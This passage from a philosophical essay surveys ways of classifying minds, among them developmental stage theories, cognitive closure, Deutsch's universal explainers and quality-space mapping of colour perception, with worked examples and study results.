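At stage 5 people can also reflect on the system of values they have made for themselves, and see that it is partial. Whatever a person is embedded in at one stage becomes an object at the next, so each stage adds possible objects and keeps the earlier ones. This gives Kegan's stages the nested structure that Worley wanted. However, Jordan and Murray argue in *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* that such theories involve unlearning as well as growth. The classes remain nested if unlearning only loosens a person's attachment to an old way of seeing, but not if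 it makes that way of seeing unavailable to her.

Researchers assign a stage with the subject-object interview, which Jennifer Garvey Berger describes in *Using the Subject-Object Interview to Promote and Assess Self-Authorship*. An interviewer talks with one person for 60 to 90 minutes about recent experiences that the person chooses. The interviewer asks what was most important about an event, what was hardest and what was at risk, and rephrases these questions until the answers begin to show the person's assumptions. A trained scorer then reads the transcript for structure, meaning how the person thinks about authority, responsibility and other people's perspectives. The topic of conversation does not affect the score, so two people who both describe a quarrel with a boss may be placed at different stages. There are five stages, with four intermediate steps between each neighbouring pair,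 which makes 21 possible scores.

One of Berger's cases raises doubt about what a score measures. Jan, a senior executive, was furious with employees who phoned their doctors or nannies during working hours. Berger concluded that Jan was embedded in an idea of loyalty she had taken from a mentor more than thirty years earlier. When Berger suggested that she could define loyalty for herself, Jan began to do so, and two months later her coach was surprised at how quickly she had changed. Apparently she was able to question the idea as soon as someone suggested it. A low score may therefore reflect what a person habitually questions, and she may be capable of questioning much more.

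The statistical evidence for the interview is modest. In a study of students at West Point, the American military academy, raters agreed on average 63% of the time. The students moved up from stage 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 while there, and their final stage correlated at 0.41 with their grade for military development, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in grades. A study of 67 executives found that those at higher stages were older and performed better as leaders. Constantin found no study of whether people skip stages or fall back.

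*Measuring Meaning Making College Students* (2026) notes that nearly all the research it reviews used qualitative interviews. *Do "adult developmental stages" theories have any pre-theoretic motivation?* argues that investigators should first observe people and see whether there is any pattern to explain. The interviews cannot show this, because the scorer must place every transcript on Kegan's scale.

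Integral Life's *In Over Our Heads* reports two sets of studies on how many adults reach each stage, with several hundred subjects each. One set used Kegan's interview and the other used Jane Loevinger's own series of stages. Both put 58% of Americans below stage 4. That leaves 42% at stage 4 or above, nearly all of them at stage 4 if the figure of under 1% for stage 5 is right. The matching percentages don't show that the two methods would place the same individuals below stage 4.

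### Commons's model of hierarchical complexity

Michael Commons, in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, orders tasks instead of people. He calls his model "non-mentalistic". Each task has a whole number, its order of hierarchical complexity, which depends only on what the task requires. A person's stage on a set of tasks is the highest order among those she completes correctly. An action belongs to the next order up if it meets three conditions:

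- Its definition refers to actions of the order below.
- It organises two or more of those actions.
- The organisation is not arbitrary, so a person cannot combine the actions in just any way and still succeed.

Commons, Li and colleagues (2014) illustrate the conditions with arithmetic in *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders*. Addition and multiplication both have order 7. Multiplication meets the first condition, since 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4, but it fails the third because the additions can come in any sequence. Working out a × (b + c) meets all three and has order 8. To work out 3 × (4 + 1), a child can add first and then multiply, which gives 3 × 5 = 15, or use the distributive law, which gives (3 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 12 + 3 = 15. If she multiplies 3 by 4 and then adds 1, she gets 13, because she can add and multiply but has not coordinated the two.

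Two rules cover combinations in general. Let h(A) be the order of action A.

- Chaining: if A and B can come in either sequence, the combination has the larger of h(A) and h(B).
- Coordination: if the sequence matters and h(A) = h(B), the combination has order h(A) + 1.

Adding up a column of numbers is chaining, so it stays at order 7 however long the column is. Working out 3 × (4 + 1) is coordination, which raises the order by one, to 8. Commons distinguishes this "vertical" complexity from "horizontal" complexity, which is the number of yes-or-no answers a task involves. For example, describing who looks at whom in a room of three people takes nine yes-or-no answers, so the task has nine bits of horizontal complexity.

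Commons therefore has a rule, which Worley lacked, for deciding which of two structures ranks higher. Worley regards the two schemes as broadly convergent and matches most of his stages to ranges of Commons's, but by rough comparison rather than by applying the rule. The order of the tasks follows from the definitions, but experiments are needed to test whether people find the higher-order tasks harder.

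### A test with laundry problems

Rasch scaling is a statistical method that places people and tasks on one scale. Each person has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. If her ability is one unit above the difficulty, her chance is about 73%, and if it is three units above, about 95%.

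Commons and colleagues recruited 113 volunteers aged 18 to 70 through online mailing lists. Each volunteer read a table of which treatments had removed a stain from a cloth, then predicted the result of a further treatment. The problems came from five orders:

| Order | What the volunteer had to do |
|---|---|
| 7 | Look up the result for a single ingredient |
| 8 | Look up the result for several ingredients together |
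| 9 | Find which of two variables determines the result |
| 10 | Find which of four variables determines the result |
| 11 | Find which two of four variables determine it, and how they combine |

The estimated difficulties ran from −4.56 to 3.94. The easiest problem of each order was harder than the hardest problem of the order below, and the correlation between order and difficulty was .983. The average jump from one order to the next was 0.655 units, compared with an average of between 0.03 and 0.08 between neighbouring problems within an order.

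People found the order 9 problems harder than the order 8 problems, even though the order 9 problems involved only two ingredients and three past results, compared with four of each at order 8. This favours Commons's explanation over the idea that the amount of information made the problems harder.

The test has weaknesses, however. Everyone worked from the easiest problems to the hardest, and the researchers counted missing answers as wrong, so volunteers who gave up early made the later problems look harder than they were. The gaps between orders are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers wrote many similar versions of five kinds of puzzle. Similar puzzles tend to be about equally hard, so the results would form clusters even if difficulty could vary smoothly. Finally, the analysis covered the difficulty of problems at a single sitting, so it cannot show that any individual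 passed through one stage on the way to the next.

### From tasks to experiences

Even a perfect ordering of tasks would not order the experiences of those who do them. A pocket calculator that handles brackets works out 3 × (4 + 1) correctly. Commons's formula puts it at stage 8 on that task, but his list of orders puts a computer running a program at order 0 because the programmer fixed every step. We can't tell from either number whether the calculator experiences anything. People can also have different experiences while doing the same task, since one child may picture three rows of five dots and another may recite a rule.

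Commons's model still relies partly on judgements about minds. Commons and colleagues put letter matching at order 3 for a pigeon and at stage 6 for a human, because letters mean something to the human. Both may be looking at the same letters, so the difference lies in the content the letters have for each. To assign the number, a researcher must first judge what a stimulus means to an animal, and a non-mentalistic model was meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

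People also perform at different levels in different areas, and Commons considers this normal. *Leading and Trailing Edge of Development* gives the example of doctors and lawyers who are brilliant at work but have messy personal lives. According to *Immunity to change*, the psychologists Basseches and Mascolo rejected global stages like those in Kegan's earlier writings and preferred an account with finer distinctions.

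Suppose Anna reaches order 12 in physics and order 9 in understanding other people, while Ben reaches order 9 in physics and order 12 in understanding people. Neither ranks above the other, so a profile describes them better than a single stage. Scoring each person by their highest order in any domain would restore a single ranking. This has some merit in a classification by capacity, because Anna can evidently coordinate whole systems. But if she still cannot do this when thinking about people after years of effort, she lacks the capacity for those particular thoughts.

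Schooling and culture could explain many of the differences between groups. Kohlberg compared the United States, Taiwan, Mexico, and isolated villages in Turkey and the Yucatán. At sixteen, Americans most often reasoned at stage 5, Taiwanese and Mexicans at stages 3 and 4, and villagers at stage 1. The villagers may have had less practice at discussing invented dilemmas with a researcher, or less use for the idea of a social contract. In an interview published by Minds at Work, Kegan connects the mentality of stage 4 with the more complex "curriculum" of modern adulthood.

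### Pre-modern minds and the rarest stage

This makes it hard to support Worley's 2017 suggestion that most people before the sixteenth century never experienced relations between systems. Nobody can interview those people, and modern villagers are a poor substitute if their scores depend on schooling. In 2020 Worley changed the claim, writing that most people, past and present, never get beyond his stage 3, the grasp of a single system, and that they manage well as long as they don't have to deal with more than one consensus about the world. Such people may be able to think further but have had no occasion to, like the medieval farmer who never met a rival worldview.

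The share of people beyond stage 3 depends heavily on how Worley's stages line up with Kegan's. Worley matches his stage 4 with either Kegan's original stage 4 or the stage 5 of Kegan's later work. Under the first match, 42% of Americans have gone beyond Worley's stage 3, compared with fewer than 1% under the second, so most Americans have not gone beyond it in either case.

There is wider agreement that the top stages are rare. Berger describes Kegan's last form of mind as "very rarely seen", and Commons writes that few individuals perform above the level of Piaget's last stage. These judgements concern performance and provide little evidence about Worley's own last stage. He now matches Kegan's stage 5 with his own stage 5 and places two more stages above it, and he says he has not reached the second of these. Worley thinks listeners can hardly distinguish wisdom two stages above their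 own from nonsense. If so, only scorers who had reached the top stages could recognise them reliably, and outsiders would have no easy way to check the scorers' judgement.

### Stages as patterns of thought

Worley can answer the evidence that development is uneven with his 2020 view that a stage is a statistical pattern in a person's thoughts, not an essence of the person. On this view, someone is at a stage when they can reliably think the type of thoughts that defines it, so a brilliant lawyer with a messy personal life is not a counterexample.

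The reply deals with the lawyer, but it makes the boundaries between classes of minds partly a matter of choice. Suppose a woman relates whole systems to one another in 30% of the situations that call for it, and a man does so in 80%. They belong to different stages if "reliably" means at least half the time, but to the same stage if it means at least a fifth of the time. Worley also says that hard work can make a person's stage look higher than it is, and that an insight may not show in a person's behaviour, which makes their stage look lower, so hardly any behaviour would count decisively against placing someone at a given stage.

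He could avoid choosing a threshold by classifying each mind by the most complex type of thought it can form, however rarely. But a record of someone's thoughts would not show a capacity she had never used.

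## Sorting minds by what they can think about

Some philosophers sort minds by what each could come to think about, including things it has never thought about. A shepherd who has never heard of electrons could learn about them, but her sheep could not, however patiently someone taught them. This way of sorting minds applies whether or not the thoughts feel like anything.

### Cognitive closure

Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) gave cognitive closure its usual definition. A type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P (or theory T) if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of P (or an understanding of T). The definition applies to types of mind and allows for learning, so a newborn counts as open to arithmetic because human minds can learn it.

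Armadillos are closed to arithmetic, and monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons are still real. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) explain in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that a limit counts as closure only if it comes from the mind itself. Our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because any creature in our position would share it, however intelligent. Questions that people fail to answer for lack of time or money don't count either.

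Being unable to perceive something is different from being unable to think about it. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, but they have a theory of it. McGinn describes a "Humean mind", named after David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of a sense impression. Such a mind could never think about atoms. It might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it would remain puzzled forever because the explanation refers to things it cannot conceive.

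Jerry Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for a similar thesis, that the structure of the human mind limits which problems people can solve and therefore what they can know. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans could solve in principle, from mysteries, which they could not. He thinks scientists with a different kind of mind might solve some of our mysteries.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that there could be things humans cannot conceive of. He points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He then imagines a whole species like this, whose members could think about magnets and lightning but never about the theory that connects them. Beings as far beyond us as we are beyond that species could truly say that humans cannot conceive of certain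 things. Nagel argues that this would still be true if those beings did not exist and everything else stayed the same, because it does not depend on their existence.

*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* formulates the thesis Nagel opposed as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then there could be someone like us who conceives that it exists. Someone is "like us" if her mental capacities are neither much greater nor much smaller than Nagel's own. Nagel attributed the thesis to Donald Davidson, who argued that we cannot make sense of a way of thinking that we could not translate into our own. An imagined species unable to understand Maxwell's equations could use the same argument to dismiss them, and it would be wrong.

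However, Nagel's argument assumes that some possible being could understand things we can't, just as we understand things that people with a mental age of nine can't. This assumption would be false if any mind above a certain threshold can learn anything, and those people fall below the threshold while other adults are above it.

### The argument from biology

Many defenders of closure think it follows from the fact that minds are products of biology. Their argument has four steps:

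1. A mind forms concepts by means of powers that it owes to its biology.
2. Biological powers have limits.
3. So each type of mind can form only some of the possible concepts.
4. So some properties of the world lie outside what that type of mind can think about.

McGinn supports the first two steps by comparing minds with bodies, which also come in different shapes suited to different tasks. Fodor argues, without relying on evolution, that any mind must have some structure, since bricks have none and learn nothing. He adds that it's hard to see how a mind's structure could fail to restrict what the mind can believe.

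Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that minds have biological constraints but rejects the inference from step 3 to step 4, because a limit on how a mind can represent the world need not limit which parts of the world it can represent. He imagines two creatures that locate points in space. One uses coordinates. The other divides the space into frames, then divides the frame that contains the point, and so on.

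Suppose the two creatures are locating a coin in a field eight metres square. The coordinate creature places it between 5 and 6 metres across and between 2 and 3 metres up. The frame creature quarters the field three times, placing the coin in the lower right quarter, then in the upper left quarter of that, then in the lower right quarter of that. Both have picked out the same square metre, and both can be as precise as they like. They may be unable to think in each other's way, but they can represent all the same locations.

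These two creatures differ if we sort minds by their representations, but they are alike with respect to location if we sort by content.

The example shows that the argument is invalid without a further premise, but not that every limit on concepts is harmless. The armadillo has no other way to represent arithmetic. Vlerick grants that some aspects of the world may be beyond human reach, and denies only that this follows from having a biological mind.

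### A partial order of thinkable contents

Let T(x) be the set of contents that mind x can think about. As with the sets of possible experiences E(x), one mind ranks above another if its set contains everything in the other's set and more. Minds with identical sets belong to the same class. If a mind can aim only at what it can represent, T(x) also limits the goals that x can have.

The result is a partial order. Take a logician born blind, who understands Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof in arithmetic. On McGinn's view he cannot grasp the concept of a visual experience of red. Then take a sighted woman with a permanent mental age of nine, who knows what red looks like but will never follow the theorem. Adding two more people gives every combination:

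| | Can think about how red looks | Can understand Gödel's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Blind man, mental age of nine | No | No |
| Sighted woman, mental age of nine | Yes | No |
| Blind logician | No | Yes |
| Sighted logician | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the four are alike in everything else they can think about. The sighted logician then ranks highest and the blind man with a mental age of nine ranks lowest. Neither the sighted woman nor the blind logician ranks above the other, because each can think something that the other cannot. A single nested series such as Worley's would have to put one of them higher or treat them as equals.

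Unranked pairs become more common as the number of independent topics grows. With n topics there are 2ⁿ possible minds. For one mind to rank above another, every topic must be open to both, closed to both, or open only to the higher one. That allows 3ⁿ combinations, but the two minds are identical in 2ⁿ of them, which leaves 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ ranked pairs.

| Topics | Possible minds | Pairs of minds | Ranked pairs | Share ranked |
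|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 58,025 | 11% |

These figures assume that any combination of topics is possible. But many topics depend on others; for example, nobody understands Gödel's theorem without understanding arithmetic. If each topic required the one before it, we could rank all different minds in a single series. So the number of pairs we can rank depends on which thoughts a mind can have without having others.

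### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G she has a concept of, and that b is F, for every other thing b she can think about. A girl who can think that Anna is tired and that Ben is hungry can also think that Anna is hungry and that Ben is tired. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as "the number seven is hungry."

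Under this rule, a mind must be able to pair each person it can think about with each property it can think about. Suppose a girl has concepts of three people and four properties, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 simple thoughts. Without the rule, a mind might be capable of any of the 2¹² = 4,096 selections from these twelve. There are 7 ways to choose at least one person and 15 ways to choose at least one property, so the rule allows only 7 × 15 = 105 selections, or 106 counting a mind with none of these thoughts.

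The constraint makes classification easier because we can list a mind's concepts instead of its thoughts. A thousand concepts of things and a thousand concepts of properties give a million simple thoughts. The order is still partial, meaning that some minds can't be ranked against each other. A girl who has no concept of Carla and a boy who has no concept of hunger may each have thoughts that the other lacks.

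It is less clear whether other animals satisfy the constraint. A bird might have one brain state that occurs when a hawk is overhead and another that occurs when a worm is underground, but no way to represent a worm overhead. Evans would say that the bird has no concept of a worm and that its brain states are not thoughts in his sense. If the constraint is a definition of thought, no animal could be a counterexample, but the classification then excludes the bird, which is awkward for a scheme meant to compare all minds.

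If the constraint is instead a claim about how minds work, it might hold in some areas of thought and fail in others. A bird might combine places and foods freely but keep its alarm at predators separate. A mind with a separate primitive for every scene, like the one in the encoding objection to Worley's classes, would violate the constraint everywhere.

### Mary and the thoughts that need an experience

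The blind logician's place in the order depends on whether some thoughts require an experience. The standard test is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, from *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would learn what it is like to see red, and concluded that some facts are not physical.

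For classifying minds, the relevant question is whether Mary can now think something that she could not think before. She could already think about experiences of red. She knew who had them, when, and what happened in their brains. Philosophers disagree about what she gains:

- On Jackson's original view she learns a new fact, so her thoughts have a new content.
- David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she gains only abilities, such as recognising red and imagining it. The facts she can think about stay the same.
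- Brian Loar held that she gains a new concept of a property she already knew under a scientific description. She has a new representation of an old content, as when someone who knows a street from a map walks down it for the first time.

Jackson later rejected his conclusion. But even if it was right, Mary would not change class when she leaves the room, because her eyes and brain worked all along. Like the blindfolded man, she lacked only the right surroundings. The blind logician is different if no surroundings could give him an experience of red.

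Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by relying on his wife's judgement. He can pick out red objects and think about them without ever experiencing red. Only a narrow group of thoughts, those about how an experience feels, seems to require having the experience. This group matters when comparing humans with bats, because McGinn holds that we can't form concepts of the experiences bats have when they echolocate. It has little bearing on whether bats and humans can both think about moths.

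### McGinn's case for human closure

It is easy to believe that armadillos are cognitively closed to some things, because we can name something they will never understand. McGinn claims that humans are closed to something too. He assumes that the brain has some natural property P that explains how it produces consciousness, and argues that we cannot identify P by either of the methods available to us. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain shows us only things arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial property could explain an experience.

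In his view, inference doesn't help. Scientists introduce unobservable things to explain what they observe, and what they observe in a brain is physical. They need only more physical properties to explain those observations, so they will never have a reason to introduce P.

He also argues that if we had the complete theory of how brains produce experience, we would understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences. That would require a concept of those experiences, which we can't form, so he concludes that the complete theory must be closed to us. He says more intelligence would not help as long as people formed their concepts of the brain and of consciousness through perception and introspection. A mind that thought about brains as we think about numbers might solve the problem easily, but he leaves open whether such a mind is possible.

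The step about inference in McGinn's argument is weaker than it looks, because researchers can use people's reports of their experience as well as what they can see in a brain. They could introduce a property to explain why particular reports go with particular brain states. This gives them a reason to look for P that McGinn leaves out, though it does not show that they will ever find it.

Vlerick and Boudry make a different objection. They distinguish representational closure, the inability to produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, the inability to find that theory intuitive. Neither kind of closure guarantees the other. People once had a firm intuitive grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly puts the earth at the centre of the universe. Physicists use quantum mechanics to make very accurate predictions, yet many cannot make intuitive sense of a particle being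 in two places at once.

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn wants to prove representational closure but offers evidence only of psychological closure, as when he writes in his 1993 book that "the head spins in theoretical disarray". This is fair to much of the book but less fair to his 1989 paper, where the steps about introspection, perception and inference are meant to show that we cannot form the concept of P at all. Vlerick and Boudry don't claim to have shown that humans can understand everything.

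A tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, illustrates the distinction. Few people, if any, can picture one, but they can easily work out some of its properties. Sliding a square in a new direction produces a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges. The tesseract has the cube's 8 corners at the start of the slide and 8 more at the end, which makes 16. It has 12 edges at the start, 12 at the end and one traced by each of the 8 moving corners, which makes 32.

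In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) use the tesseract to argue that people can accurately represent things they can't imagine. So T(x) should include whatever x can represent and reason about correctly. If it included only what x finds intuitive, a physicist would move to a higher class just by getting used to her equations.

### Writing, mathematics and instruments

A human with a pencil can achieve much more than a human brain on its own. Boudry and colleagues distinguish bare brains from "scaffolded" ones, which have the support of tools and other people. Writing stores more than memory can. Mathematics lets a scientist reason about a climate that she could never model in her head, and instruments turn ultraviolet light into something she can see. She can also rely on what other people understand. Probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the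 discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientists understand it collectively.

They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and predict that humans will never understand curved space-time. The prediction turned out to be false, although human biology has hardly changed since then. Vlerick compares the mistake to judging what a crane can lift by its operator's muscles.

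To compare minds fairly, we should allow each one any tool it could learn to use. Minds would still differ, since a monkey with a pencil still can't do arithmetic. But allowing tools raises the question of whether we are sorting individuals or communities. If a scientific community understands something that none of its members understands alone, it can think about more things than any of them can, and we could put it in a different class from its members.

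Boudry and colleagues go further and ask defenders of closure to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving their chosen mystery. Hardly anyone could meet that standard, since nobody knows which tools people will invent. The history of science is also weaker evidence for optimism than it may seem, because the theories people have come to understand cannot include any that are beyond them, however many of those exist.

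They also suggest that progress in understanding may become slower and take more effort without ever stopping at a definite point. In that case, T(x) has no sharp boundary, and whether a theory belongs in it depends on how much effort we allow.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that human understanding has no such limits and that people can understand anything that can be explained. He makes this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. He rejects the suggestion that parts of reality are beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. If our brains lack only speed and memory, he says, computers can supply both. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

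The first half of the dilemma relies on a result from computer science, that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are universal. An explainer must also be able to create explanations, and he guesses that this ability arrived in humans in a single jump. He thinks an artificial intelligence would have to make the same jump, and would then be a person.

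If Deutsch is right, minds fall into two classes, those that can understand anything that can be explained and those that can't. Every human, every possible alien scientist and Nagel's higher beings would belong to the first. Sheep and bats would both belong to the second, but they may differ greatly in what they can represent, so telling them apart would still require the partial order.

People with a permanent mental age of nine are a difficult case. If no amount of time or help would bring them to understand Maxwell's equations, then being human is not enough to make someone a universal explainer. Deutsch could reply that they would eventually understand the equations with better explanations and better tools, but nobody has tested this prediction.

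### Memory, time and missing concepts

One contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a truly universal computer needs unlimited memory and must accept any program, whereas humans have finite brains that nobody can wipe and reload. Another answers that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This seems right about memory, but it is harder for people to get more time. Someone who did one step a second, day and night, for eighty years would finish about 2.5 billion steps. A computer that does a billion steps a second would do the same work in 2.5 seconds, and an hour of its work would take the person more than 100,000 years.

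Deutsch would tell her to use the computer. But someone can carry out a computation, or own a machine that does, without understanding the result. A contributor to the discussion imagines teaching his kindergarten self the rules for manipulating logical symbols. The child could perform every operation, but he wouldn't know why he was doing it. If he forgot a rule, he couldn't work it out again. Perhaps the child and his instructions together make up a system that understands, even though the child doesn't.

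Even unlimited memory and time would not get us to a theory that required a concept no combination of ours could produce. Deutsch and Boudry and colleagues both stress that human thought is open-ended, and people can certainly combine their concepts without limit, but that doesn't mean they can reach every concept. For example, someone who can only add and subtract fours and sixes can make infinitely many numbers but no odd ones.

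Fodor thought human concepts were limited in roughly this way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued that all lexical concepts, those that single words express, are innate. If so, new concepts can only be combinations of the innate ones, and he saw no guarantee that these would be enough for true science. Vlerick finds the innateness claim implausible because it implies that Aristotle was born with whatever is needed to think about protons.

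People also seem to acquire concepts by means other than combination. A student can learn to identify acids with litmus paper before a chemist tells her what an acid is. Physicists use analogies, and one analogy can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, whose orbits Isaac Newton had explained by comparing the planets to a cannonball fired from a mountain. McGinn agrees that we can form the concept of a molecule by analogy with visible objects, but he denies that we can form a concept of the property that explains consciousness by analogy with anything we see in a brain.

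The second half of Deutsch's dilemma fails even if McGinn is wrong about the brain. A theory that humans cannot understand might be an ordinary scientific theory that some other kind of mind understands easily. Nagel's imagined species would be wrong to conclude that magnets are supernatural because it cannot understand Maxwell's equations. Deutsch is right about humans only if people can build, borrow or reach by analogy every concept that a true explanation requires. Nobody has shown that they can, and nobody could refute the claim by explaining a missing concept to us, because if we understood the explanation, the concept would not be missing.

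## Sorting minds by what they can sense and imagine

Animals that live in the same wood detect different parts of it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used *Umwelt*, the German word for "environment", to mean the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it and acts in it. In his best-known example, a female tick waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, and then lets go. If she lands on something warm, she feels her way to a patch without hair and bores in to suck blood. Uexküll thought these few signals made up nearly her whole world, which contains none of the colours or birdsong that a walker notices.

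Researchers can sort animals this way by presenting signals and watching how the animals respond. But a list of the signals an animal responds to doesn't establish that it feels anything. A machine with a chemical sensor, a thermometer and a touch sensor could go through the same steps as the tick.

### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) concerns what such a list leaves out. Nagel assumes that bats have experiences. Most bats find their prey by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. They use the echoes to perceive distance, size, shape and movement, much as humans use sight, but no human sense works the same way.

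People who try to imagine being a bat can draw only on their own experience. A man can picture himself with webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic by day. Nagel points out that this tells the man only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat. Nagel concludes that we can understand some facts about experience only if our own point of view is similar enough to the one they concern. But a Martian without eyes could understand lightning as well as any human physicist.

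A point of view in this sense is not private. One woman can usually understand what another woman's headache is like, because both have human bodies and brains. Understanding another mind becomes harder the less it resembles one's own.

If Nagel is right, a person classifying minds can know that bats have experiences humans lack, but she can't describe those experiences and so can't sort them. She will make fine distinctions among human experiences and treat all of a bat's echolocation experiences as one kind. A bat classifying minds would make the opposite mistake. Nagel adds that failing to imagine an experience is no evidence that it doesn't exist, since Martians who could not imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that humans have none.

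At the end of the paper, Nagel suggests an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences in terms that even creatures unable to have them could understand. He thought the structure of perception was the most promising place to begin.

### How to build a quality space

A quality space is a map of sensory qualities in which distance stands for difference. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues that qualities seem impossible to describe only when people try to describe them one at a time. It is easy to describe red by its relations to other colours, for example as closer to orange than to green. He and the philosopher Austen Clark developed the idea in detail, and the usual procedure has four steps:

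1. Show an observer many pairs of colours and ask how different the two colours in each pair look, on a scale from 0 upwards.
2. Treat each answer as the distance between two points.
3. Find the arrangement of points that fits all the distances best, adding a dimension whenever the fit is poor.
4. Compare the shape of the arrangement with the shape of another observer's. Turning a map round or flipping it over makes no difference, because the distances stay the same.

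Rosenthal objects to the first step, which Clark accepts. When someone reports how similar two of their experiences are, nobody can independently check what they experienced, or whether it was the same yesterday. Rosenthal prefers to measure just noticeable differences. Two stimuli are just noticeably different if the observer can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. An experimenter starts with one colour, moves outwards by the smallest steps the observer can detect, and stops where the stimulus becomes imperceptible. This method is better for comparing species, because a pigeon can't rate similarity on a scale but can learn to peck the odd one out for a reward.

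The resulting map reflects how colours look to the observer rather than their physical properties. Many different mixtures of wavelengths look exactly alike to humans, so they share one point. *Quality-space theory in olfaction* (Young, Keller and Rosenthal, 2014) shows how the same method could map smells, although smell is in various ways more complex than colour.

Some qualities don't fit on such a map as single points. *Modeling Mental Qualities* gives the example of an object that looks crimson when a person looks straight at it, but red, and no particular shade of red, at the edge of her vision. A small region might represent this less specific red better than a point.

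A more serious limit is that people can also discriminate stimuli they perceive only subliminally, doing better than chance when they believe they are guessing. Rosenthal concludes that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, and he uses the same quality space for conscious and unconscious ones. *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* concludes from this that a quality space cannot define how an experience feels. Young and colleagues agree that a separate theory must explain which perceptions are conscious. A quality space can therefore describe how a creature's experiences would be related if it had any, but it doesn't show that the creature has any.

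### A colour-blind observer's map

In an invented example, two observers rate the differences among red, green, yellow and blue from 0 to 8. One has typical vision and the other cannot tell red from green, so their maps differ.

| Pair | Typical observer | Colour-blind observer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and green | 6 | 0 |
| Yellow and blue | 8 | 8 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 5 | 4 |

Mapping the typical observer's answers takes two dimensions. Red and green go 3 units to either side of the centre, and yellow and blue go 4 units above and below it. The distance from red to yellow is then √(3² + 4²) = 5, which matches the table.

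The colour-blind observer's answers fit on a line. Yellow is at one end, blue is at the other, and red and green share the point halfway between them, since 4 + 4 = 8. The map has lost a dimension, and two points that the typical observer keeps apart have merged. (Real red-green colour blindness is often partial, and real colours also differ in brightness, so the merging is rarely this complete.)

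We can use such maps to rank observers. One observer ranks above another if she can tell apart every pair of colours that the other can, and some pairs that the other can't. In the example, the typical observer ranks higher. A few people have four kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the eye instead of three, and some of them can tell apart colours that look identical to typical observers.

The ranking is only partial. Jenny Bosten and colleagues reported in 2005 that people with a common form of colour deficiency could distinguish some pairs of colours that typical observers could not. Since each group can distinguish some pairs that the other cannot, neither ranks above the other. The same is probably true of many pairs of species, which is one reason to describe animals' perception along several dimensions instead of giving each animal a single rank.

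### Matching colours without labels

Comparing two people's colour maps usually involves assuming in advance which colours correspond. For example, a researcher might line up one person's red with the other's and measure how well the rest fits. To avoid this assumption, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the colour labels, had a computer match the maps using only the distances between colours, and then used the labels to check the result.

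The calculation looks for the matching with the smallest mismatch. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j for one observer, and D′ the corresponding distance for the other. A matching π assigns to each colour of the first observer a colour of the second. Its mismatch is

L(π) = Σ [D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j))]²

where the sum covers every pair of colours. A mismatch of zero means that the two maps have exactly the same shape. In the invented example, no matching between the typical and the colour-blind observer has a mismatch below 40, even though there are 24 to choose from. The actual study used a version of the calculation that assigns probabilities to matches, called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport.

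Kawakita and colleagues collected judgements of 93 colours online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, and used an online test to check those reports. Most of the second group probably had red-green deficiencies. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant judged more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people to make each map, and repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

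| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is among the best three | Correct colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
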